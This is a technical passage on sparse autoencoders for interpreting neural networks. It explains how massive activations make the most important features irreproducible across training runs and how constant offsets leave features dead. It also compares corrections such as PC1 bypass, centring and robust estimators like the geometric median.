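For most of these dictionaries, the usual score is close to the content score. Gemma Scope 2 is an exception, with an FVU of 12% and a content FVU of 27% for one of its middle-layer SAEs. The median also doesn't show some variation within Gemma Scope, where the ratio reached 1.56 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B.

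The low ratio for OpenAI's SAEs depends on the scale used to measure the error. These SAEs normalise each token's activation before encoding it, so a massive activation cannot dominate the normalised data. For one dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 on the normalised scale but 10.9 on the scale of the original activations.

Delisle and Tan imitated Qwen Scope's filter with the cutoffs on vector length described earlier. In the early and middle layers they tested, this lowered the ratio to about 1.03. At layer 18, one SAE's content FVU fell from 2,077% to 34%. (Above 100%, the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the mean.) Its ordinary FVU rose from 23% to 33%, so the usual score had looked better when it included the tokens that the SAE reconstructed worst.

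The SAE had presumably never seen those tokens in training, so its errors on them are weak evidence about its features on ordinary text. But the errors matter when researchers insert the reconstructions into the model. Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAE on filtered activations, and its content FVU on ordinary tokens was 13.4%, versus 13.6% for a standard SAE. When they replaced the activations of all tokens with reconstructions, however, GPT-2's next-token loss was 5.32 with the filtered SAE and 4.11 with the standard one. A user of a filtered SAE could avoid this higher loss by leaving the activations of extreme tokens unchanged.

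Filtering also did not always help. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the filtered SAE had a content FVU of 34% on ordinary tokens, compared with 28% for the standard SAE.

### The most important features often fail to recur

If SAE features are the units in which a model represents information, separate training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

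Such a result would matter less if the features that failed to recur were unimportant, so Delisle and Tan ranked features by importance. They replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, set one feature to zero, and recorded how much the next-token loss increased. Researchers use rankings like this to decide which features to study, such as when tracing how a model arrives at an answer. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run.

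In five models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run. A random 50 would have included only 19 to 27 such features. The problem is limited to the top of the ranking. In all five models, the share of the 300 most important features that recurred was above the dictionary's average.

The features responsible point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's *PC1 alignment*, the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would average an alignment of about 0.001. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate, and the few above 0.6 recurred in every run. Between these two thresholds, each model had 38 to 106 features that almost never recurred (0% to 2.6%). These features jointly rebuild PC1, and Delisle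 and Tan call them *tiles*.

### Why PC1 has no unique sparse reconstruction

PC1 itself is well defined, but an SAE can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose that a token's activation is $x=a\,v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction and $a$ is positive. One feature pointing along $v$ would be enough. Delisle and Tan also construct an exact solution from two features. Take any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, and let

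$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$$

If both features fire with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-)=a\,v$$

This works for every $u$ and every $\theta$, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. Two more features pointing the opposite way handle negative values of $a$. TopK doesn't favour the single aligned feature, because it limits how many features fire, not how strongly they fire.

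Different seeds can therefore produce different solutions. Suppose one SAE uses $u$ and another uses a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Any feature from the first pair then has a cosine of $\cos^2\theta$ with any feature from the second. At $\theta=60°$ this is 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7, although both SAEs reconstruct exactly the same activation.

The same example shows why removing one of these features does so much damage. Let $a=1{,}000$ and $\theta=60°$. The two features contribute $500v+866u$ and $500v-866u$, which add up to $1{,}000v$. Removing the first leaves $500v-866u$, which has half the original PC1 component and a large component along $u$ that the original activation lacked. The squared error is 1,000,000, the same as if both features were removed. For features with a PC1 alignment of 0.04, removing one would cause 6.25 times as much squared error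 as removing both. A feature can therefore rank as highly important only because it was cancelling part of another feature.

To test whether this happens in real SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. This left PC1 intact but still produced 88% to 100% of the original increase in loss in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In GPT-2, the separate effects of the top 50 features added up to 4.8 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), while removing 455 PC1-aligned features together raised the loss by only 2.4 nats. Both results fit the cancellation account.

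Doubling the number of features in GPT-2 SAEs did not solve the problem, since the number of tiles stayed about the same. The choice of ablation mattered more. Instead of setting a feature to zero, one can replace its value with another value it takes when it fires. When features were ranked using this ablation, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, compared with 5.5% before. This is probably because massive activations vary so little that the replacement value is close to the original and preserves the cancellation. But in Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred even with this method.

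### Three ways to correct the ranking

*PC1 bypass* removes PC1 before training. The SAE receives $P_\perp(x-\mu)$ as its input, and the PC1 component and the mean return afterwards:

$$\hat x=\mu+\text{SAE}\big(P_\perp(x-\mu)\big)+v_1v_1^\top(x-\mu)$$

The model still receives the PC1 component on which its attention sinks depend, but the SAE no longer has to encode it. A simpler correction keeps the existing SAE and leaves features with a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01 out of the ranking. This excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features that fire. The table shows how often features recurred in another run:

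| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | Top 50 with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

There is little reason to retrain if only the ranking matters. However, the newly selected features have smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, the average increase in loss from removing a feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, which suggests that most of the original importance came from broken cancellations.

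Bypass can also improve the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B spent about 63 of their 64 active features on PC1-aligned directions. Bypass frees these features for other content. In Qwen, it lowered content FVU from 33.0% to 21.8% and cut the extra loss from inserting the reconstruction into the model by 44%. In the other models, the relative drop in content FVU was only 0.8% to 4.9%. Bypass uses one additional number per token, the PC1 coefficient. When one active feature was removed to offset this, Qwen kept 99% of the improvement and three other models kept 68% to 80%, so the additional number doesn't explain most of the gain.

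The third correction adds a penalty $\beta\lVert z\rVert_1$ on the total strength of the active features. In the two-feature example, the strengths add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is 2,000 at 60°, while a single aligned feature has a strength of only 1,000. The penalty therefore favours the aligned solution. With $\beta=0.3$, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Content FVU stayed at 13.9%, and the number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5.

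With the penalty, the number of features with a PC1 alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred across runs, compared with 3% before. The penalty thus led different runs to similar solutions, but not to the simplest one, which would use a single aligned feature.

It also needs careful tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, the same penalty shut down nearly all the features, and the SAE explained none of the content variance.

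### Are the corrected features more useful?

The clearest test of usefulness concerned subject–verb agreement. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. The edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and a similar edit based on a different noun did not.

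| Model | Standard ranking | Without PC1-aligned features | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In three of the affected models, the five features chosen from the standard top 50 never produced a successful edit, while those chosen after either correction sometimes did. But most edits still failed, and a reproducible feature does not necessarily control the behaviour in question.

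Sparse probing showed no such benefit. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topics and emotions on the 20 most informative features of each SAE. Bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising, because the features are selected by how well they predict the label. PC1 carries little information about these labels, so the misleading features would rarely have been selected even without bypass.

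Bypass had mixed effects on interpretability. One language model described each feature from examples, and a second used the description to predict where the feature fires. For GPT-2's 100 most important features, bypass raised the average AUROC from 0.47 to 0.73 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral tested them. When the two swapped roles, the average rose only from 0.67 to 0.72. Scores also rose in the other strongly affected models, but fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the test included texts in which a similar feature fired, GPT-2's gain disappeared for one of the two pairings.

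Automated interpretability scores are in any case weak evidence about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomized. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models. A feature may therefore score well because it tracks a regularity in the text, such as the occurrence of a single word.

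### Where the problem is small

The problem depends on how much of the variance PC1 holds. In the two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 held 78% and 70% of the variance, the most important features already recurred more often than average. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11%, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. The ranking method also matters. When Delisle and Tan ranked Gemma-2-9B's features by activation times gradient instead of by ablation, only 16% of the top 50 recurred. Bypass raised this to 46.5%, still below the dictionary's average.

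Llama-3.1-8B falls in between. Its tiles fire almost exclusively at the start token, so they affect fewer predictions and take up less of the ranking. Where massive activations are concentrated at the first token, ignoring that position may be enough. In GPT-2, excluding the first token from the loss used for ranking raised the share of top features that recurred from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. This would work less well in Qwen-2.5-7B, which also has massive activations at later tokens.

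Bypass helped much less in DINOv2-base, an image model in which PC1 held 96% of the variance across image patches. The SAE had an FVU of 1.3% but a content FVU of 34.3%, which bypass lowered only to 33.3%. With bypass, the share of all features that recurred fell from 29% to 17%, so a correction that makes top features more reproducible in language models does not necessarily make the whole dictionary more reproducible in other kinds of models.

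### Seed dependence beyond PC1

Even in the language models, bypass usually changed the share of all features that recurred between runs by less than five percentage points, although it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's share from 48% to 61%. With bypass, the share was between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the most important features vary between runs, but most of the remaining variation must have other causes.

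Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this variation by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of the text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

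Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, which seems to contradict the finding that the most important features are the least reproducible. But they removed random samples of stable and unstable features, and a few dozen tiles would hardly show up in such a sample. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. PC1 was probably also less dominant in the activations that Gerasimov and colleagues used, since their SAEs explained 89% of GPT-2's variance rather than 99.6%.

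Like the tiles, the unstable features rarely recur individually, but the subspace they span in one run closely matches the subspace they span in another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned for the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. Within such a plane, as along PC1, many sets of features can reconstruct the data about equally well. The experiment shows that this ambiguity is enough to produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all of them in real models.

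The sparsity rule also affects how often features recur. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, and both later papers confirm this. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% of the features in a ReLU SAE were unstable, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%).

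Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several TopK runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

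## Why do outlier dimensions leave SAE features unused?

Massive activations distort SAEs by dominating the variance. An outlier dimension with almost the same large value on every token, like column C in the earlier table, barely affects PCA. But it can harm an SAE more, because it shifts each feature's score by about the same amount on every token. Many features then never fire.

Simon and colleagues traced this effect while investigating why dead features are common in some models and rare in others. They trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features were dead in GPT-2, but 72% were dead in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. The layers with many dead features had a few coordinates with large, nearly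 constant values.

The same problem occurred in Bird-MAE, an audio model for birdsong. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes SAEs in which about 80% of features were dead from the start of training. Across 300,000 activations, coordinate 296 was always between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the other 1,023 coordinates mostly stayed between −10 and 10.

### How a constant offset determines which features fire

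A feature's *pre-activation* is the score that the encoder gives it before TopK. If the biases start at zero, the initial pre-activation of feature $i$ is $w_i^\top x$, where $w_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights. Splitting the activation $x$ into its mean and its deviation from the mean gives

$$z_i=\underbrace{w_i^\top\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w_i^\top(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the input.

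Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 on every token, 999 others vary independently around zero with standard deviation 1, and each feature's weight vector has length 1. The varying coordinates then give each feature a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate shifts the feature's input by +10, so the feature fires on practically every token, while a weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10, so the feature never fires. A typical weight in 1,000 dimensions is about 0.03 in magnitude, so most features either fire on practically every token or never fire.

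Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates, which makes $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ the total variance. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 32. Only the length of the mean matters, so ten coordinates with a mean of 316 would have the same effect as one with a mean of 1,000.

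### Deriving the share of dead features

The encoder weights start out random, so by the earlier result on random projections, the dot product of a feature's weights with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance $\lVert v\rVert^2/d$ in $d$ dimensions. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across features, while the signals have a typical standard deviation of $\sigma_r=\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. This makes the shifts $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$ times as spread out as the signals, regardless of $d$.

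Now take a feature with a shift of $-t$ and check it on $N$ tokens. It is positive on a token if the signal exceeds $t$. For a Gaussian signal, the expected number of such tokens is $N\,[1-\Phi(t/\sigma_r)]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Simon and colleagues treat the feature as dead when this number is below one, which happens when

$$t>C\sigma_r,\qquad C=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)$$

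For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. The exact number of tokens matters little, since $C$ rises only from 3.7 to 4.8 between 10,000 and a million. The share of features with a shift below $-C\sigma_r$ is then

$$P(\text{never positive})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-C\,\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d}{\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac C\gamma\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, being positive is not enough, because a feature also has to be among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same $k$ features are largest on every token. A feature must then exceed a fixed threshold, the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features surpass. This threshold lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations up the distribution of shifts. Putting it in place of zero gives

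$$P(\text{never in the top }k)=\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac C\gamma\right)$$

The result includes the features that are never positive. Simon and colleagues mostly used 8,192 features with $k=64$, for which $t_k$ is 2.42:

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 | Live features out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |
| Limit for very large $\gamma$ | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

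In the limit, the same 64 features fire on every token and carry no information about the text by being active.

The derivation assumes that every feature has the same signal strength, which is reasonable only if the variance is spread over many directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features are dead at initialization even when there is no offset. This concentration of variance is a separate problem from the offset, and whitening removes it.

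### Do real models follow the formulas?

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial data, made from sparse combinations of known directions plus an offset in one coordinate. The share of features that were never positive closely matched the first formula, and the second became accurate once $\gamma$ exceeded about 3. The results followed the same curves when they varied the spread of the data instead of the offset, which confirms that their ratio matters and not the size of the offset alone.

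They then calculated $\gamma$ for 454 layers from 19 models and compared it with the share of dead features at the start of training. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features that are never positive and 0.89 for those excluded by TopK. A value of 1 would mean that $\gamma$ ranks all the layers in order of their share of dead features. They fitted no parameters to the data, which makes the correlations more convincing. However, layers of the same model resemble each other, so the test has far fewer than 454 independent cases.

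The correlations also depend on how $\gamma$ is measured. Multiplying a token's activation by 10 multiplies all its pre-activations by 10, so the same features fire. But a few tokens with very large activations can greatly increase $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ and make $\gamma$ misleadingly small. Simon and colleagues therefore normalised each token before computing $\gamma$, but trained the SAEs on the original activations. In the image model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3. Without normalisation, layers with a higher $\gamma$ in that model tended to have fewer dead features, with a correlation of −0.61.

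### How heavy tails keep some features alive

The value of $C$ assumes that each feature's signal is Gaussian across tokens. This assumption is more plausible here than for concept directions, because untrained features point in random directions and random projections often look Gaussian. But it fails in some layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M. Where $\gamma$ was between about 5 and 15, some layers had 5% to 15% fewer permanently negative features than the formula gives.

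A heavy-tailed signal occasionally overcomes a large negative shift. In layer 8 of ESM3, which is close to Gaussian, the largest signal along one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations. In layer 29, Simon and colleagues measured the largest signal along each of 5,000 random directions and found a median of 8.0 standard deviations. A feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations should be dead according to the formula, but in layer 29 it would fire on a few tokens.

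This happened with an excess kurtosis of only 1.1, slightly below that of a logistic distribution. Replacing 4.26 with 8.0 in the formula lowers the share of features that are never positive from 20% to 5% at $\gamma=5$, and from 39% to 30% at $\gamma=15$. The observed differences are about as large.

The finding also helps explain where heavy tails come from. In ESM3, the kurtosis of random projections closely followed the kurtosis of the coordinates, with a correlation of 0.97. If the heavy tails came from many independent components, random projections would be nearly Gaussian. The correlation instead suggests that some tokens lie much further from the mean than others, or that a few heavy-tailed directions hold much of the variance.

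A live feature isn't necessarily useful, though. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 counts as alive, but it gets a gradient only on those tokens. Heavy tails therefore probably increase the number of live features more than they improve the dictionary.

### Why training repairs the problem slowly

An SAE subtracts a learned bias $b$ from every activation, so the shift would disappear if training moved $b$ to the mean. Meanwhile, dead features contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so they receive no gradient from it and their weights stay the same. They can fire again only if other parts of the SAE change.

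Features that are positive on some tokens but never reach the top $k$ recover fairly fast. Early in training, the features aligned with the mean become very active to reconstruct it. Once they reconstruct it, their activations shrink and other features can enter the top $k$. On artificial data with $\gamma=20$, this recovery took about 200,000 steps, even when Simon and colleagues kept the bias fixed. The same decline also pushes some live features below zero. These losses offset half of the recovery at $\gamma=20$ and nearly all of it at $\gamma=30$.

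Features that are never positive depend on the bias, and they stayed dead throughout training when it was fixed. A trainable bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After two million steps, it had reached only about 90% at $\gamma=20$ and 50% to 70% at $\gamma$ of 30 or more.

Since the weights of these features haven't changed, we can apply the formula again with $\gamma$ multiplied by the share of the mean that the bias has yet to learn. At $\gamma=20$, once the bias has learned 90% of the mean, the effective $\gamma$ is 2 and 1.7% of features remain permanently negative. At $\gamma=30$, once it has learned 60%, the effective $\gamma$ is 12 and 36% of features remain permanently negative. These percentages don't include features that died during training.

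The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient of an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the mean, but the gradient of the bias does not. The features therefore reconstruct the mean long before the bias can, which leaves little error to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze the features at $\gamma=20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the features were trained too, the bias reached only 87% in a million steps.

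As a result, two layers can start with equally many dead features but recover at different speeds. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead, as the formula predicts. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. Dividing all activations by a constant would leave $\gamma$ unchanged but should speed up the recovery.

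Standard methods for reviving features do not remove the offset either. Gao and colleagues introduced AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK had no direct effect on features with negative pre-activations, because it also applies ReLU. It didn't make the bias learn faster either. It mainly kept the pre-activations of live features from dropping below zero during the recovery, which helped considerably when $\gamma$ was between 10 and 20 but little when it was 30 or more.

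Another method is *resampling*, which resets dead features during training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) pointed the reset features towards activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Without centring, resampling could instead produce features that fire on almost every token, because a typical activation at $\gamma=15$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the mean.

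### What centring achieves

The simplest solution is to set the bias to the centre of the activations before training begins. The shift is then zero for every feature, and the SAE needs no extra computation when it runs. This lowered the initial share of dead features from 83% to almost zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of normal training, compared with about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring.

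The features also matched known structure better. On artificial data with $\gamma=40$, Simon and colleagues compared each true direction with the most similar learned feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. For ESM3, they counted how many of 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot at least one feature could detect with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found.)

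| Dictionary size | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 features thus detected more concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192. This may be partly because it had more live features. In a separate test on ESM3, with 64 active features per token instead of 16, only about 1,400 of an uncentred SAE's 8,192 features were alive. The concept comparison covers only one layer of one model, and only concepts that had already proved at least moderately detectable in the related model ESM2. It is good evidence that dead features waste capacity, but weaker evidence that centring improves each surviving feature.

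The benefit of centring depends on the model. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on all the language models in their comparison, even without centring. *Towards Monosemanticity* centred its activations in 2023, but some later work did not. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, used raw activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M and started the bias at zero. This probably did little harm, because Simon and colleagues found that only 3.6% of features were dead at the start in the neighbouring layer 2.

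Centring also can't prevent features from dying for other reasons. Gao and colleagues started their SAEs with a centred bias, but up to 90% of features still died when they took no further measures. When Simon and colleagues set the sparsity penalty too high in a centred ReLU SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, about 80% of features died during training.

For Bird-MAE, the OSU NLP Group removed the outlier by recording activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each feed-forward block. This LayerNorm multiplies coordinate 296 by a learned gain close to zero. Normalising each token without such gains is less effective because it rescales the whole activation, so the offset's share of it stays the same. In ESM3, this normalisation reduced dead features to about 20%, possibly because a shorter mean is quicker to learn, but the SAE detected fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline.

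### Should the centre be the mean or the geometric median?

Subtracting the mean can itself create an offset, because a few extreme tokens can shift the mean. In the earlier example of a massive activation among 1,000 independent coordinates, suppose we raise the first coordinate's value on 1% of tokens from 1,000 to 15,000, which is close to the largest activations in LLaMA2-70B. The mean of that coordinate is then 150, and subtracting it gives ordinary tokens an offset of −150 and a $\gamma$ of 4.7, computed over those tokens alone. About 94% of features would then never reach the top 64 on an ordinary token. The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the data, lies only about 0.3 from the true centre.

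Simon and colleagues compared the two in their 19 models. In 15 of them, the mean and the geometric median were so similar that the choice made no difference. In the other four, a small number of tokens with extreme lengths made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these, the mean also pointed in a clearly different direction, with cosine similarities between 0.29 and 0.72. This is the share of features that were dead at the start of training:

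| Model and layer | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, centring on the mean was worse than not centring at all. These are extreme cases, because Simon and colleagues chose the layer with the largest difference in each model. They also didn't report how many features were still dead after training. Even so, the geometric median was never much worse than the mean, and calculating it took only 500 tokens per model.

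The geometric median gave practically the same results as the median of each coordinate and trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, so the experiment doesn't show that it is better than other robust centres. Simon and colleagues preferred it because it does not require choosing how much to trim, and because they considered it *affine-equivariant*. When the data undergo any shift or invertible linear transformation, an affine-equivariant centre changes in the same way. For example, doubling one coordinate of the data should double that coordinate of the centre.

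The geometric median does not have this property. *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods* (2023) notes that the property can fail even when we only rescale individual coordinates. For example, the geometric median of the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) is (0, 0.58), where the lines to the three points meet at angles of 120°. If we double all the vertical coordinates, the top point moves to (0, 4), but the geometric median stays at (0, 0.58) instead of moving to (0, 1.15). The mean's vertical coordinate does double, from (0, 0.67) to (0, 1.33).

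The geometric median is guaranteed to move with the data only under shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which preserve distances or multiply them all by the same factor. It is still better in this respect than the median of each coordinate, which can change when we rotate the coordinate system. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) make use of the fact that other linear transformations can change the result. They transform the data linearly, take the geometric median and reverse the transformation, which gives a different centre in which some directions count for more.

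The mistake doesn't affect the results on dead features, because Simon and colleagues calculated the centre in the same coordinates they trained the SAEs in. But it matters for anyone who also whitens the activations, because whitening the geometric median of the original activations generally doesn't give the geometric median of the whitened ones.

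## Which robust estimators suit activations, and what do they guarantee?

A robust estimator limits how far a few unusual tokens can move an estimate of the centre or covariance. The usual measure of robustness is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single token can move it any distance. The best possible value is about one half, because no rule can tell good tokens from bad once the bad ones outnumber the good.

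An estimate can be badly wrong without breaking down, so the size of the error matters too. We can calculate it in the earlier example of 1,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, except that the first coordinate is 1,000 on a share $p$ of tokens.

### Robust centres

The true centre of the ordinary tokens is zero. The table shows how far the outliers move each estimate of it.

| Centre | Shift at $p=1\%$ | Shift at $p=10\%$ | Breakdown point |
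|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 2% removed at each end | 0.02 | 83 | 2% |
| Median of each coordinate | 0.01 | 0.14 | 50% |
| Geometric median | 0.32 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Median of means, groups of 10 | 1.1 | 98 | about 5% |

The *trimmed mean* sorts the values of each coordinate, removes a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. It works as long as the outliers at each end fit within the share removed there, so the analyst needs an upper limit on how common they are. Its error also depends on the tails of the good data. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a share $\epsilon$ of bad values causes an error of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ standard deviations if the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ if we know only that the variance is finite. With 1% bad values, these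 errors are about 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations, up to a constant factor.

Because the *geometric median* $m$ minimises the sum of distances to the tokens, it satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i-m}{\lVert x_i-m\rVert}=0$$

Each term has length one, so every token pulls on the centre with the same strength, however far away it is. In $D$ dimensions, the ordinary tokens in the example lie about $\sqrt D$ from their centre. Moving $m$ by a small distance $\delta$ makes them pull back with a total strength of about $(1-p)\,\delta/\sqrt D$, while the outliers pull with strength $p$. The two balance at

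$$\delta\approx\frac{p}{1-p}\sqrt D$$

This gives 0.32 for $p=1\%$ and $D=1{,}000$. Raising the outliers' values from 1,000 to a million would hardly change the error, but it grows with the dimension, reaching 0.65 for 4,096 coordinates. A more careful calculation would not remove this growth. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) cites a proof that badly placed outliers can always cause an error of order $\epsilon\sqrt D$. The error is harmless for centring an SAE, because the shift is only about 1% of an ordinary token's length.

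Weiszfeld's algorithm computes the geometric median by repeated weighted averaging:

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\lVert x_i-m_t\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert x_i-m_t\rVert}$$

If the algorithm starts from the mean in the example, the first coordinate goes from 10 to 0.35 after one step and 0.32 after two. Each step takes about $nD$ multiplications for $n$ tokens, which is little compute even with thousands of coordinates, and a random subset of tokens is often enough. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the geometric median of neural network embeddings this way. Sampling error has a length of about $\sqrt{D/n}$, so in the example the sample needs about 10,000 tokens before this error falls to the 0.32 caused by outliers.

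The median of each coordinate does better than the geometric median in the table because the outliers occupy only one coordinate. If we spread the same displacement evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, each median moves by 0.013 and the combined error is 0.40, slightly worse than the geometric median's 0.32. The choice between them depends on whether the extreme values are concentrated in a few of the model's coordinates, as massive activations are.

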